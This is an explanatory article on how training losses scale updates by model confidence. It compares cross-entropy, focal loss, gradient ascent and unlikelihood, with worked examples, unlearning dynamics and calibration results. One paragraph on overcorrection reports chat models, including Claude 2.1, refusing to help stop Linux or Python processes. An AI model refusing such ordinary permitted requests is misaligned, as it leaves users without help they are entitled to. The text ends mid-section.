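# Confidence-dependent gradient scaling and its effects on training stability

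## What does it mean for a training update to depend on confidence?

Confidence-dependent gradient scaling is a property of the loss functions used to train classifiers and language models, by which the size of the correction from one training example varies with the probability the model already gives to that example's answer. Some losses make the largest corrections when that probability is near 1, some when it is near 0, and some make corrections of about the same size at any probability. The property matters most after a model's main training, when developers fine-tune it on a narrower task, remove text it has memorized, or train against unsafe behaviour. The model often starts out giving a high probability to the output developers want to remove, and a loss that scales corrections poorly can leave the fault in place or ruin the model.

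### Logits, softmax and confidence

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j)

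Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the results. An image classifier works the same way, with categories in place of tokens.

A model completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" might assign a probability of 0.99 to "Sydney" and 0.005 to "Canberra", the right answer, leaving 0.005 for Melbourne, Perth and every other token. (This example treats each city's name as one token, though real vocabularies may split it into pieces.) Logits of 5.29 for Sydney, 0 for Canberra and 0 for all other tokens combined would produce these probabilities, since e^5.29 is about 198 and e^0 is 1, which makes Sydney's share 198/200. A gap of just over five in the logits therefore makes Sydney about 198 times as likely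 as Canberra.

Confidence here means the probability that a model gives to a particular token or response, right or wrong, not anything the model may write about how certain it is. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 0.99 and Canberra 0.005. Sydney is a confident mistake, which means a wrong token or response with a probability near 1.

### Losses and gradient steps

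Training changes logits only indirectly, by changing the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers it uses to compute them. A loss function scores the model's output on a training example with a single number, which is larger when the output is worse. The standard loss for language models is the negative log-likelihood, or cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token. If the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.005, the loss is 5.3. At 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and at 0.99 it would be 0.01.

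The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. A gradient step moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the engineer chooses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists peak rates for the open model OLMo 2 of 0.0003 in its main training and 0.00001 in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning starts from a strong model and uses less data, so smaller steps are safer.

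Losses are easiest to compare by their gradients on the logits, which lie between the loss and the parameters. The gradient on a token's logit shows how the loss acts on that token before backpropagation carries the signal to the parameters. For a single small step, *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) expresses fine-tuning objectives as weighted combinations of the same token-level gradients. Losses therefore differ largely in the weight they give each token. If that weight changes with the probability the model assigns to the token, the update depends on confidence.

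A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that corrects one answer also changes others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) studies how a model's confidence on one example changes after an update on another. In Ren's analysis, the change depends on how strongly the update pushes, how similar the two examples are (judged by the network's gradients), and what the model currently predicts for the example whose confidence is being measured. An update that makes "Sydney" less likely after "The capital of Australia is" will probably also affect the answer to "The capital of New South Wales is", where Sydney is correct.

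### Three ways to correct Sydney

A trainer can raise the right answer, lower the wrong one, or train on the pair.

Raising the probability of the right answer is ordinary fine-tuning, with "Canberra" as the target. Lowering the probability of the wrong answer requires only an example of what the model should not write. This suits unlearning, the removal of private or copyrighted text, because there may be no correct answer to replace it. A trainer can also use both answers, with "Canberra" as the chosen one and "Sydney" as the rejected one, and compute the loss by comparing them. Lambert uses the common term for this, a contrastive loss.

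The table shows the result of each if someone could adjust the logits by hand just enough to make those for Sydney and Canberra equal.

| Change to the logits | Sydney | Canberra | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Canberra up by 5.29 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.003 |
| Sydney down by 5.29 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Canberra up and Sydney down, by 2.645 each | 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.034 |

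Lowering only Sydney's logit gives a third of the probability to Melbourne, Perth and nonsensical tokens, because nothing in the training signal identifies Canberra as the correct answer. Real losses act on every logit at once, so the actual figures differ, but the signal still lacks that information. Training on the pair of answers supplies it, but a loss that measures only the gap between them does not determine how probable either becomes.

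### Where the push is strongest

Suppose the trainer decides to lower the probability of the token "Sydney". With one possible loss, the update is strong when that probability is 0.99, weaker at 0.5 and almost zero at 0.01, where there is little left to correct. A loss with the opposite shape produces a very small update at 0.99 and larger ones as the probability approaches zero. A flat loss produces an update of the same size at one in a million as at 0.99.

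The judgement reverses for a token whose probability should go up. The standard loss pushes such a token up with a strength of one minus its probability, so the push on Canberra is nearly at full strength at 0.005 and fades as the probability approaches 1. A loss that concentrates on tokens with a fairly high probability would hardly move Canberra, and the confident mistake would remain. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, call losses of that kind "prior-leaning" and those that push hardest on unlikely tokens "prior-averse".

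Reducing the gradient from unlikely tokens can still make sense, because the training data may be wrong. Suppose another model correctly gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99, but the training set contains "Sydney" by mistake. The target token again has a very low probability, and a loss that depends only on that probability treats the error in the data exactly as it would treat a confident mistake by the model. How strongly to update on improbable targets therefore depends on whether the model or the data is more likely to be right.

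An update that never shrinks is dangerous for a different reason, because it keeps changing the model after the correction has worked. Gradient ascent, a common method of unlearning, increases the standard loss on the unwanted text. That loss, minus log p, cannot fall below zero, but it grows without limit as p approaches 0. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, point out that the update from an example the model has already forgotten keeps a constant size, so each step can move the output as far as the step before it.

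If each step lowers Sydney's logit by 1 and leaves the other logits alone, Sydney's probability falls from 0.99 to about 0.2 after six steps and to about two in ten million after twenty. Eighty more steps make no noticeable difference to this answer, but they move the logit four times as far as the first twenty did. This is a problem because the model also uses the parameters behind that logit for questions about New South Wales and for everything else it can do.

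### Divergence, collapse and overcorrection

A run diverges when it keeps moving away from its starting point without settling. The run just described diverges if nobody stops it, with Sydney's logit near −95 after a hundred steps and near −995 after a thousand. Too high a learning rate can also cause divergence, when each step overshoots by more than the last.

Collapse is a rapid loss of general ability. A model that could once name capitals now answers a question about France, or a simple sum, with "the the the the". Lambert's other examples include sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is readable but reaches a wildly wrong answer. Fine-tuning normally has little effect on scores in broad multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU, but Lambert has seen them drop by 10 to 20 points when something in the training set-up is badly broken.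 Divergence can lead to collapse, though the text may stay readable for a while as the probabilities drift.

Overcorrection is a change that goes beyond the fault it was meant to fix. The model remains fluent but learns too broad a lesson, as when training against "Sydney" leaves it unable to name the capital of New South Wales. Lambert gives a well-known case from early chat models, in which a user asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) and the model refused to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused a similar request about Python processes in 2023. Lambert cautions against blaming these refusals on the training method alone, because the developers' data guidelines also contributed, as did deployment settings such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

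### From one token to a whole response

Sydney and Canberra are single tokens, but most answers are longer. A model's probability for a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(response) = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(n)

Suppose the model writes the full sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and each of the first five tokens has a probability of 0.95. The product of those five probabilities is 0.774. The full response then has a probability of 0.766 if it ends with Sydney, which has a probability of 0.99, and 0.0039 if it ends with Canberra, which has a probability of 0.005. The ratio between the two responses is still 198 to 1, because only the last token's probability differs.

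As responses get longer, length soon affects their probability more than anything else does. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 3 in 100,000, although the model was fairly confident at every position. A loss whose gradient scaled with this raw product of token probabilities would treat nearly all long responses as improbable.

Logarithms make such numbers manageable by turning the product into a sum, in this case 100 times −0.105, or −10.5. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) measures confidence in a response as this sum divided by the number of tokens, which gives −0.105 in the example, the logarithm of 0.9. But averaging can hide a very unlikely token. If one of the hundred tokens instead has a probability of 0.005, the typical probability per token falls only from 0.90 to 0.85.

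It matters in practice which of these quantities a loss acts on. Lambert describes instruction fine-tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests, as updating the model per token, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback tunes whole responses. Penalizing the whole response "The capital of Australia is Sydney" also penalizes its first five words, even though only the last word is wrong.

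### The reference model

A response's probability means little by itself, so trainers compare it with the probability under a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before the training in question. If the probability was 3 in 100,000 under the reference model and is now 3 in 10 million, the response has become a hundred times less likely. According to Lambert, the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

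Some losses scale the update by comparing the model with a reference model. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses, and negative preference optimization, which trains only on unwanted responses, both shrink the update as the model moves away from the reference. Length then matters less, because a long response starts out equally improbable under both models, which makes the initial ratio of its probabilities 1.

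Many training runs also use the reference model as an anchor, by adding a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model and the reference. "Divergence" here means a difference between two probability distributions, not a failure of training to settle. For language models, it is usually the average, over text that the current model generates, of the logarithm of the ratio of the current model's probability to the reference model's.

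The uncorrected model in the Sydney example has a KL divergence of 0 from its reference. A perfect repair, which swaps the two cities' probabilities to give Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.005, has a divergence of 5.2 on that prompt. A penalty on this divergence therefore discourages the repair as well as the damage, and the trainer has to decide how heavily to weigh it.

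## How large is each loss's update at each level of confidence?

The gradient of a loss with respect to a token's logit is the product of two rates. The first is how steeply the loss changes with the token's probability, which depends on the choice of loss. The second is how fast the probability changes with the logit, which the softmax function fixes for every loss. This formula covers cross-entropy, focal loss, gradient ascent and unlikelihood training.

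### Deriving the gradient weight

Take one position in a text and one target token, which may be a right answer to make more likely or a wrong one to make less likely. Call its logit z and its probability p, and let S be the sum of e^z(j) over all the other tokens. Then

p = e^z / (e^z + S)

If z rises slightly and the other logits stay where they are, p rises at the rate

dp/dz = e^z S / (e^z + S)² = p (1 − p)

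because e^z / (e^z + S) is p and S / (e^z + S) is the remaining 1 − p. This rate is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and it shrinks towards zero at both ends. Adding 0.1 to a logit lifts a probability of 0.5 to about 0.525, but it lifts a probability of 0.99 only to 0.991. Probabilities near 0 or 1 are therefore hard to move under any loss, unless the loss itself compensates.

Now let the loss be f(p), any smooth function of the target's probability, with slope f′(p). By the chain rule, its gradient on the target logit is f′(p) × p (1 − p). The size of that gradient is the gradient weight:

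W(p) = |f′(p)| p (1 − p)

The sign of the slope sets the direction. Training moves the logits so that the loss falls, so a loss that decreases as p grows pushes the token up, and a loss that increases with p pushes it down. Li and colleagues prove the formula as a lemma for decreasing losses, the kind that fine-tuning needs, and the same derivation works for penalties. (Their printed lemma lacks a minus sign, so it describes the step that training takes and not the gradient. The sizes agree.)

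For cross-entropy, f(p) is −log p and its slope is −1/p. The 1/p cancels the factor p in the formula and leaves W(p) = 1 − p. Without that cancellation, a correct answer with a probability of 0.005 would get almost no update.

### The same line for every loss

The other logits receive gradients too. Raising the logit of some other token i reduces the target's probability at the rate p × p(i), so the gradient on that logit is −f′(p) × p × p(i). The gradient on the whole vocabulary is therefore one multiplier, f′(p) × p, times a list consisting of 1 − p for the target and −p(i) for each other token. The list depends only on the model's current predictions, so the choice of loss affects only the multiplier and its sign, and all such losses push the logits along the same line. The list sums to zero, so the gradients on the other logits together equal W(p) in the opposite direction.

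In the Sydney example, the model gives Sydney 0.99, Canberra 0.005 and everything else 0.005. Cross-entropy with Canberra as the target raises Canberra's logit by 0.995, lowers Sydney's by 0.99 and lowers the others by 0.005 in total, before multiplying by the learning rate. The loss 1 − p has a slope of −1 with respect to p, while cross-entropy has a slope of −1/p, so 1 − p changes the logits in the same proportions but by a factor of p less, which here is 200 times less. With Sydney as an unwanted target, unlikelihood lowers Sydney's logit by 0.99 and gradient ascent lowers it by 0.01, and both change the logits in the same proportions.

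If a model had only this one prompt and a trainer could adjust its logits freely, two losses that both raise the probability of Canberra would move the logits along the same path at different speeds. The multiplier matters more in real training, where each step adds up the gradients of thousands of tokens. Suppose a batch contains 900 target tokens with a probability of 0.99 and 10 with a probability of 0.01. Under cross-entropy, the gradient weights total 9 for the 900 tokens and 9.9 for the 10. Under the loss 1 − p, the totals are 8.9 and 0.1, so the 10 unlikely tokens have little effect on the update.

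*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to read these gradients. When cross-entropy is used to match a model to a target distribution, the gradient on each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. Subtracting any loss's logit gradient from the predicted probability therefore gives the target that the loss is in effect training towards at that moment. With cross-entropy on Canberra, the implied target for Canberra is 1. With a probability-weighted loss such as 1 − p, it is 2p − p², which is just under 0.01, while the implied target for Sydney is still 0.985.

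The same subtraction also distinguishes the two penalties. Unlikelihood's implied target for Sydney is always 0, while gradient ascent's is 2p − 1, where p is Sydney's current probability. At p = 0.99, the gradient ascent target is 0.98. Below p = 0.5 it is negative, and it approaches −1 as p approaches 0. A model cannot output a negative probability, so gradient ascent has no target it can reach.

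### Five losses compared

The table applies the formula to five losses. Logarithms are natural, and "up" and "down" show whether the loss raises or lowers the probability of its target token.

| Loss | Direction | W(p) | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −log p | up | 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Focal loss, gamma 2 | up | (1 − p)² (1 − p − 2p log p) | 0.000003 | 0.0029 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
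| 1 − p | up | p (1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Gradient ascent, log p | down | 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Unlikelihood, −log(1 − p) | down | p | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

When a model makes a confident mistake, it gives the right answer a very low probability and the wrong answer a very high one. This case is therefore on the far right of the table for losses that raise the right answer's probability, and on the far left for losses that lower the wrong answer's probability.

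Gradient ascent is cross-entropy with its sign reversed, so both weight a token's update by 1 − p. This weight suits a token whose probability should rise, but when the probability should fall, the update is weak while the model is confident and grows as p drops. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), has slope 1/(1 − p), which cancels the factor 1 − p in the softmax derivative p(1 − p) and leaves a weight of p. Its update is therefore strongest on tokens the model is confident in.

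*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) proposed the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. The paper adds this penalty, with a coefficient alpha, to ordinary cross-entropy on the true next token. An unwanted token with probability p then gets a downward push of (1 + alpha) × p. Cross-entropy contributes p, as it does for every non-target token, and the penalty contributes alpha × p. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) first writes the same penalty's gradient in terms of the probability, where it has a factor of 1/(1 − p) that grows without limit as p approaches 1. In the gradient on the unwanted token's logit, that factor cancels and the weight never exceeds 1. The paper also analyses a penalty that, for a single token, equals p. Its weight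 is p (1 − p), which matches the weight of the loss 1 − p but acts in the opposite direction.

Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p) to the power gamma, which shrinks the updates from examples the model already gets right. At low p, however, its updates are larger than those of cross-entropy. With gamma 2 and p = 0.1, the gradient weight is 1.10, against 0.90 for cross-entropy. Raising p lowers both the cross-entropy and the factor multiplying it, and the second effect adds a term containing log p to the gradient. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) derives the ratio of the focal-loss gradient to the cross-entropy gradient and finds that it is above 1 up to a threshold probability and below 1 beyond it. The paper puts the threshold at about 0.4 for gamma 1, and solving its formula for gamma 2 gives about 0.3. Above 0.3, the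 gamma 2 weight falls quickly, to about a 35th of the cross-entropy weight at p = 0.9 and less than a 3,000th at p = 0.99.

The loss 1 − p is now common in fine-tuning. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) treats it and cross-entropy as the two widely used choices. Some implementations, such as that of Xie and colleagues, get the same gradient by multiplying cross-entropy by a "detached" p, which the software treats as a constant when it computes the gradient. If a programmer forgets to detach p, the loss becomes −p log p, whose slope changes sign at p = 0.37. Each training step would then make a right answer below that value, such as Canberra at 0.005, less likely.

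Another reason to compare losses by gradient weight is that two quite different formulas can behave alike. An appendix to *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) replaces focal loss with another function whose gradient also becomes small once the model favours the right class. With gamma at 2, an image detector reached an average precision of 34.0 with focal loss and 33.8 with the replacement, compared with 31.1 for cross-entropy. The paper concludes that the exact form of the loss isn't crucial.

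### Where the weight peaks

The shape of f helps predict the confidence level at which a loss's update is largest. The factor p (1 − p) is symmetric and peaks at 0.5, but the slope of f can shift the peak to either side. Li and colleagues prove that a decreasing loss has its largest weight at 0.5 or above if it is concave (steeper as p rises), and at 0.5 or below if it is convex (flatter as p rises).

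For a penalty, the rule applies after reversing the sign of f. Gradient ascent minimizes log p, which becomes −log p when reversed. This is convex, so the update peaks in the lower half of the probability range. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), becomes log(1 − p), which is concave, so its update peaks in the upper half. Applying the rule that convex losses favour unlikely tokens without reversing the sign gives the wrong half in both cases.

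Li and colleagues also use a family of losses, (1 − p^α)/α, that moves smoothly between the two types. Its weight is p^α (1 − p), which peaks at α/(1 + α). As α approaches 0, the loss approaches cross-entropy and the peak moves to 0. The peak is at 0.5 when α = 1 and at 0.91 when α = 10. At that last value, the largest weight is only 0.035, and a token with probability 0.01 gets a weight of about 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. The convexity rule gives only the peak's location, so two losses that peak in the same half can still give very different weights to a confident mistake.

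### From logits to parameters

Backpropagation could distort these weights between the logits and the parameters. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) examine this in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* for reinforcement learning, where each token's loss is cross-entropy times a score for how good the response was. They prove that the size of the gradient one token produces at any layer lies between two multiples of 1 − p. The multiples depend on how much the later layers can shrink or stretch a signal. The proof also applies to any loss in the table if W(p) replaces the score times 1 − p, because the losses differ only in the multiplier.

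The bounds may be very far apart in a deep network. If each of 28 layers could scale a signal by between 0.9 and 1.1, the upper bound would be about 390 times the lower one (a factor of 275 from the layers and up to 1.41 from the logits), so the measurements are more persuasive than the proof. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on logic puzzles, sorted the tokens into four groups by probability p, and measured the gradient over all parameters, averaging over ten batches. The size of the gradient was roughly proportional to 1 − p.

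The researchers then updated the model only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25. This changed the probabilities of the likely tokens more than training on those tokens directly did. A large gradient weight on one token can thus affect a second token more than the second token's own gradient does.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics, but only when the training responses came from a nearly current version of the model. With older responses, the pattern reversed and likely tokens dominated the updates. Clipping caused the reversal by dropping a token's gradient when its probability had moved too far since the model wrote the response. A weight calculated from the loss alone can therefore be misleading when the training method multiplies it by another factor.

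### A worked run with two outcomes

The table gives the push at fixed probabilities, but during training the push changes as the probability changes. The following hypothetical calculation illustrates this with only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The right answer's logit stays at 0, and the wrong answer's logit z starts at 4.6, which gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99. Training lowers z continuously at a rate equal to the gradient weight.

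With two answers, p = e^z / (1 + e^z). Gradient ascent has the weight 1 − p, so

dz/dt = −1 / (1 + e^z)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^z and integrating gives

z + e^z = C − t

where C is the value of the left side at the start, 103.6. Unlikelihood has the weight p, and the same steps lead to

z − e^(−z) = C − t

with C = 4.585. Solving both equations at several times gives these values for the wrong answer.

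| Time | Gradient ascent: probability | Gradient ascent: logit | Unlikelihood: probability | Unlikelihood: logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 4.6 | 99% | 4.6 |
| 5.6 | 98.9% | 4.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 50 | 98.0% | 3.9 | 2.3% | −3.7 |
| 102.6 | 50% | 0 | 1.1% | −4.5 |
| 108.2 | 1% | −4.6 | 1% | −4.6 |
| 200 | about 10⁻⁴² | −96.4 | 0.5% | −5.25 |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | −896.4 | 0.1% | −6.9 |

Gradient ascent takes about 103 time units to lower the probability of the wrong answer to 50%, then only 5.6 more to reach 1%. Unlikelihood takes 5.6 units to reach 50%, then about 103 more to reach 1%. The total time is the same, but halfway through, the unlikelihood model is nearly repaired while the gradient ascent model still gives the wrong answer 98% of the time.

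Because of the slow start, a trainer might well see no progress at time 50 and raise the learning rate tenfold. The wrong answer would then become unlikely much sooner, but its logit would also fall ten times as fast from that point on. The earlier example, in which every step lowered Sydney's logit by 1, applies to gradient ascent only after the token has become unlikely.

The delay is longer when the model is more confident in its mistake. Gradient ascent takes about 1,005 time units to lower the wrong answer's probability from 99.9% to 50%, while unlikelihood takes 7.9. The time grows with the odds in favour of the wrong answer for gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of those odds for unlikelihood. Letting the right answer's logit move as well would halve the times for both losses.

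Unlikelihood's updates do not stop completely either. With only two answers, lowering the wrong one through −log(1 − p) is the same as raising the right one through cross-entropy, because 1 − p is the right answer's probability. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) points out that cross-entropy has no finite minimum when a model can classify its training data perfectly, so the model's weights keep growing throughout training. The unlikelihood and gradient ascent runs both technically diverge, but between times 200 and 1,000 unlikelihood moves the logit by less than 2, while gradient ascent moves it by 800. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed negative preference optimization to slow this drift, think some divergence is probably unavoidable in unlearning and object to its speed.

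Penalizing p itself gives the update a weight of p (1 − p), and p takes 108 time units to fall to 50% and another 108 to reach 1%. The update shrinks as p nears 0, as it should, but it is also small when p is near 1, so a confident mistake lasts about as long as it does under gradient ascent.

### Two tests for a loss

These runs suggest checking whether any loss meant to correct a model produces large updates when the model is confidently wrong, and whether those updates shrink once the error is corrected.

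Gradient ascent makes small updates when the model is confident in a wrong answer and large ones after that answer has become unlikely. Its weight is 0.01 when the wrong answer has a probability of 0.99, and 0.99 when that probability has fallen to 0.01. Changing the learning rate doesn't fix this, because it scales both weights equally and leaves their ratio at 99 to 1. Unlikelihood, cross-entropy on the right answer, and focal loss all make large updates on confident mistakes and small ones after the mistakes are corrected, though focal loss's updates shrink earlier than cross-entropy's. Updates from the loss 1 − p and the direct penalty on p also shrink after correction, but on a confident mistake they are only about 1/25 of their maximum size.

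Both tests depend on the trainer having identified the fault correctly. When the error is in the training data, the small update from 1 − p is an advantage, as it was in some of the fine-tuning experiments by Li and colleagues. When the loss is a penalty, the test for fading also counts the fault as gone once Sydney has become unlikely, but if there are more than two possible answers, the probability may have moved to another wrong one, such as Melbourne.

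## Does focal loss correct confident mistakes?

Focal loss produces hardly larger updates than cross-entropy on a confident mistake. When the model gives the correct answer, Canberra, a probability of 0.005, the gradient weight is 1.04 for focal loss with gamma 2 and 0.995 for cross-entropy. Focal loss mainly shrinks the gradients from easy examples, so it can help correct a confident mistake when thousands of easy examples would otherwise outweigh it. It also changes the model's final confidence, sometimes too much.

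### A flood of background

Facebook researchers introduced focal loss in 2017 to train RetinaNet, an object detector that checks about 100,000 candidate regions in every image for objects. Regions showing only background may outnumber those with objects by 1,000 to 1. A detector soon learns to reject most background regions, but each one still produces a small gradient, and together these gradients can overwhelm those from the few regions with objects.

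*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* counters this by multiplying cross-entropy by a power of 1 − p:

FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ log p

Here p is the probability of the correct label, whether that is "object" or "background", and γ (gamma) sets how quickly the factor falls as p rises. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, a region with p = 0.9 has one-hundredth of its cross-entropy loss, while a region with p of 0.5 or less keeps at least a quarter.

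Focal loss with gamma 2 raised RetinaNet's average precision (a measure of detection accuracy) from 31.1 to 34.0. Other values gave smaller gains, reaching 32.9 at gamma 0.5, 33.7 at gamma 1 and 32.2 at gamma 5. The cross-entropy baseline already gave extra weight to objects, so focal loss improved on what a fixed weight per class could achieve. With a larger network, focal loss reached 36.0, while the best version of training only on the hardest regions reached 32.8.

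The paper also describes a training run that diverged, but that run used cross-entropy. The network initially gave every region a probability of about 0.5 of containing an object. The researchers fixed the problem by setting the bias of the last layer, a constant added to its output, to about −4.6, so that every region started at 0.01. Cross-entropy then trained normally and reached 30.2.

The gradient weights may explain why the starting probability mattered so much. Suppose 100 of 100,000 regions contain objects. At a starting probability of 0.5, the total weight under cross-entropy is about 50,000 for the background regions and 50 for the objects. At 0.01, the totals are about 1,000 and 99. Focal loss alone would not have helped much, because at 0.5 no region is easy yet, and the background total would still be about 30,000. With both focal loss and a starting probability of 0.01, the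 background total is about 0.3. The researchers used the low starting probability in all their later experiments, so their results don't show whether focal loss can prevent divergence without it.

### One hard example among a thousand

Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on 1,000 examples in a batch and 0.1 on one other. Under cross-entropy, the easy examples have a total gradient weight of 100 and the hard one has 0.9, or 0.9% of the batch total. Under focal loss with gamma 2, the easy examples total 2.9 and the hard one has 1.1, or about 28%.

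The hard example's weight grew by only about a fifth. Its share of the batch's total weight rose because the easy examples' weights fell by 97%, which reduced the total from about 101 to 4. If the batch contained only the hard example, switching from cross-entropy to focal loss would make little difference.

If the hard example is mislabelled, that 28% of the gradient weight comes from a labelling error. A robust loss reduces the influence of examples with large errors, and *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* describes focal loss as doing the opposite.

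### Fewer confident errors, about as many errors

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

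Mukhoti and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset to find when its calibration went wrong. After epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the cross-entropy on the test images began to rise. The increase came entirely from misclassified images, because the network was growing more confident in its wrong answers. Training with cross-entropy keeps the weights growing even after the network has fitted its training images, which increases the magnitude of all the logits, including those behind its mistakes.

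Focal loss weakens this effect by reducing the gradient from training images that the network already classifies confidently. The researchers measured each training image's gradient in the network's last layer at epochs 10, 100 and 200. Focal loss and cross-entropy produced similar gradients at epoch 10, but the gradients then shrank faster with focal loss. The last layer's weights were at first larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy, but later became smaller.

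On CIFAR-100, focal loss with gamma 3 reduced ResNet-50's calibration error from 17.5% to 5.1%. The network still misclassified almost as many test images (22.8%, compared with 23.3%) but was less confident in its answers. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, re-evaluated networks from the same project and found that the benefit grew steadily with gamma. For ResNet-50, they measured calibration errors of 18.1% with cross-entropy and 13.4%, 8.6% and 5.0% with gammas of 1, 2 and 3.

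Temperature scaling is a much simpler remedy that achieves most of the same benefit. It divides all of a trained model's logits by one number, the temperature, chosen on held-out data. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident without changing which answer it ranks first. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiment, temperature scaling reduced the cross-entropy network's calibration error from 17.5% to 3.4%, which is better than focal loss alone. Combining the two methods gave 2.0%.

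Gamma also has an upper limit. Mukhoti and colleagues note that when gamma is 7 or more, the gradient almost disappears by the time the correct answer's probability reaches about 0.5. Training can then stall before the model assigns the correct answer a high probability.

### When the correction goes too far

In the same experiments, focal loss worsened the calibration of a classifier of film-review sentences. With gamma 3, its calibration error rose from 7.4% to 16.1%. The best temperature was 0.5, which doubles the logits, so the loss had overcorrected and made the model underconfident. If such a model passes doubtful cases to a person, it will include many that it would have answered correctly.

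*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that this tendency is built into the loss. A loss is strictly proper if only the true probabilities minimize it on average. Cross-entropy has this property, but focal loss lacks it whenever gamma is above zero.

Suppose a two-class model cannot distinguish between 100 training examples, of which 90 have the label A and 10 the label B. The correct probability for A is 0.9. Under cross-entropy, the 90 examples push A up at that probability with a total weight of 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the 10 examples push it down with 10 × 0.9 = 9, so training settles there. With focal loss and gamma 2, the totals at 0.9 are about 0.26 up and 11 down, so the probability of A falls until the two balance, at about 0.69.

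With two classes, focal loss makes the model underconfident unless it predicts exactly 50–50 or complete certainty. With more classes, Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the model is underconfident whenever its top probability is above 0.5, but it can be overconfident when its probability is spread thinly over many classes. The order of the classes stays correct in every case, so the model still picks the best answer. The paper's exact correction divides each predicted probability by the ratio of the focal-loss gradient to the cross-entropy gradient at that probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, this turns 0.69 back into 0.9.

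This proof applies to a model that reaches the true minimum of the loss over unlimited data, so it doesn't contradict the good results on CIFAR-100. A large network that has memorized a small training set is usually overconfident, and the bias of focal loss can cancel some of that overconfidence. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found evidence for this explanation on CIFAR-10. The best gamma was 0 for a network with 8 layers, 1 for one with 20 and 2 for one with 110. When they cut the training data for the largest network to a tenth, the best gamma rose to 3. On a larger set of house-number photographs, focal loss did not improve calibration, and it did worse than cross-entropy on most of 30 further datasets.

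In *AdaFocal*, Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet using a schedule from Mukhoti and colleagues, which sets gamma to 5 when the model gives the correct class a probability below 0.2 and to 3 otherwise. The calibration error was 16.8%, compared with 2.9% for cross-entropy, because the model was underconfident at almost every confidence level. The same schedule had worked well on the CIFAR datasets. Choosing gamma therefore requires knowing how overconfident the model would be without focal loss.

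### Adjusting gamma during training

Even within one model, the best gamma depends on the confidence level. Ghosh and colleagues sorted a CIFAR-10 network's predictions by confidence into 15 equal groups. A gamma of 4 gave the lowest calibration error overall. In the least confident group, gammas of 4 and 5 worked well, while 3 left the network overconfident. In the middle group, 3 worked best, and 4 and 5 left the network underconfident.

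Their method, AdaFocal, gives each group its own gamma and updates it after every epoch using held-out data:

new gamma = old gamma × e^(confidence − accuracy)

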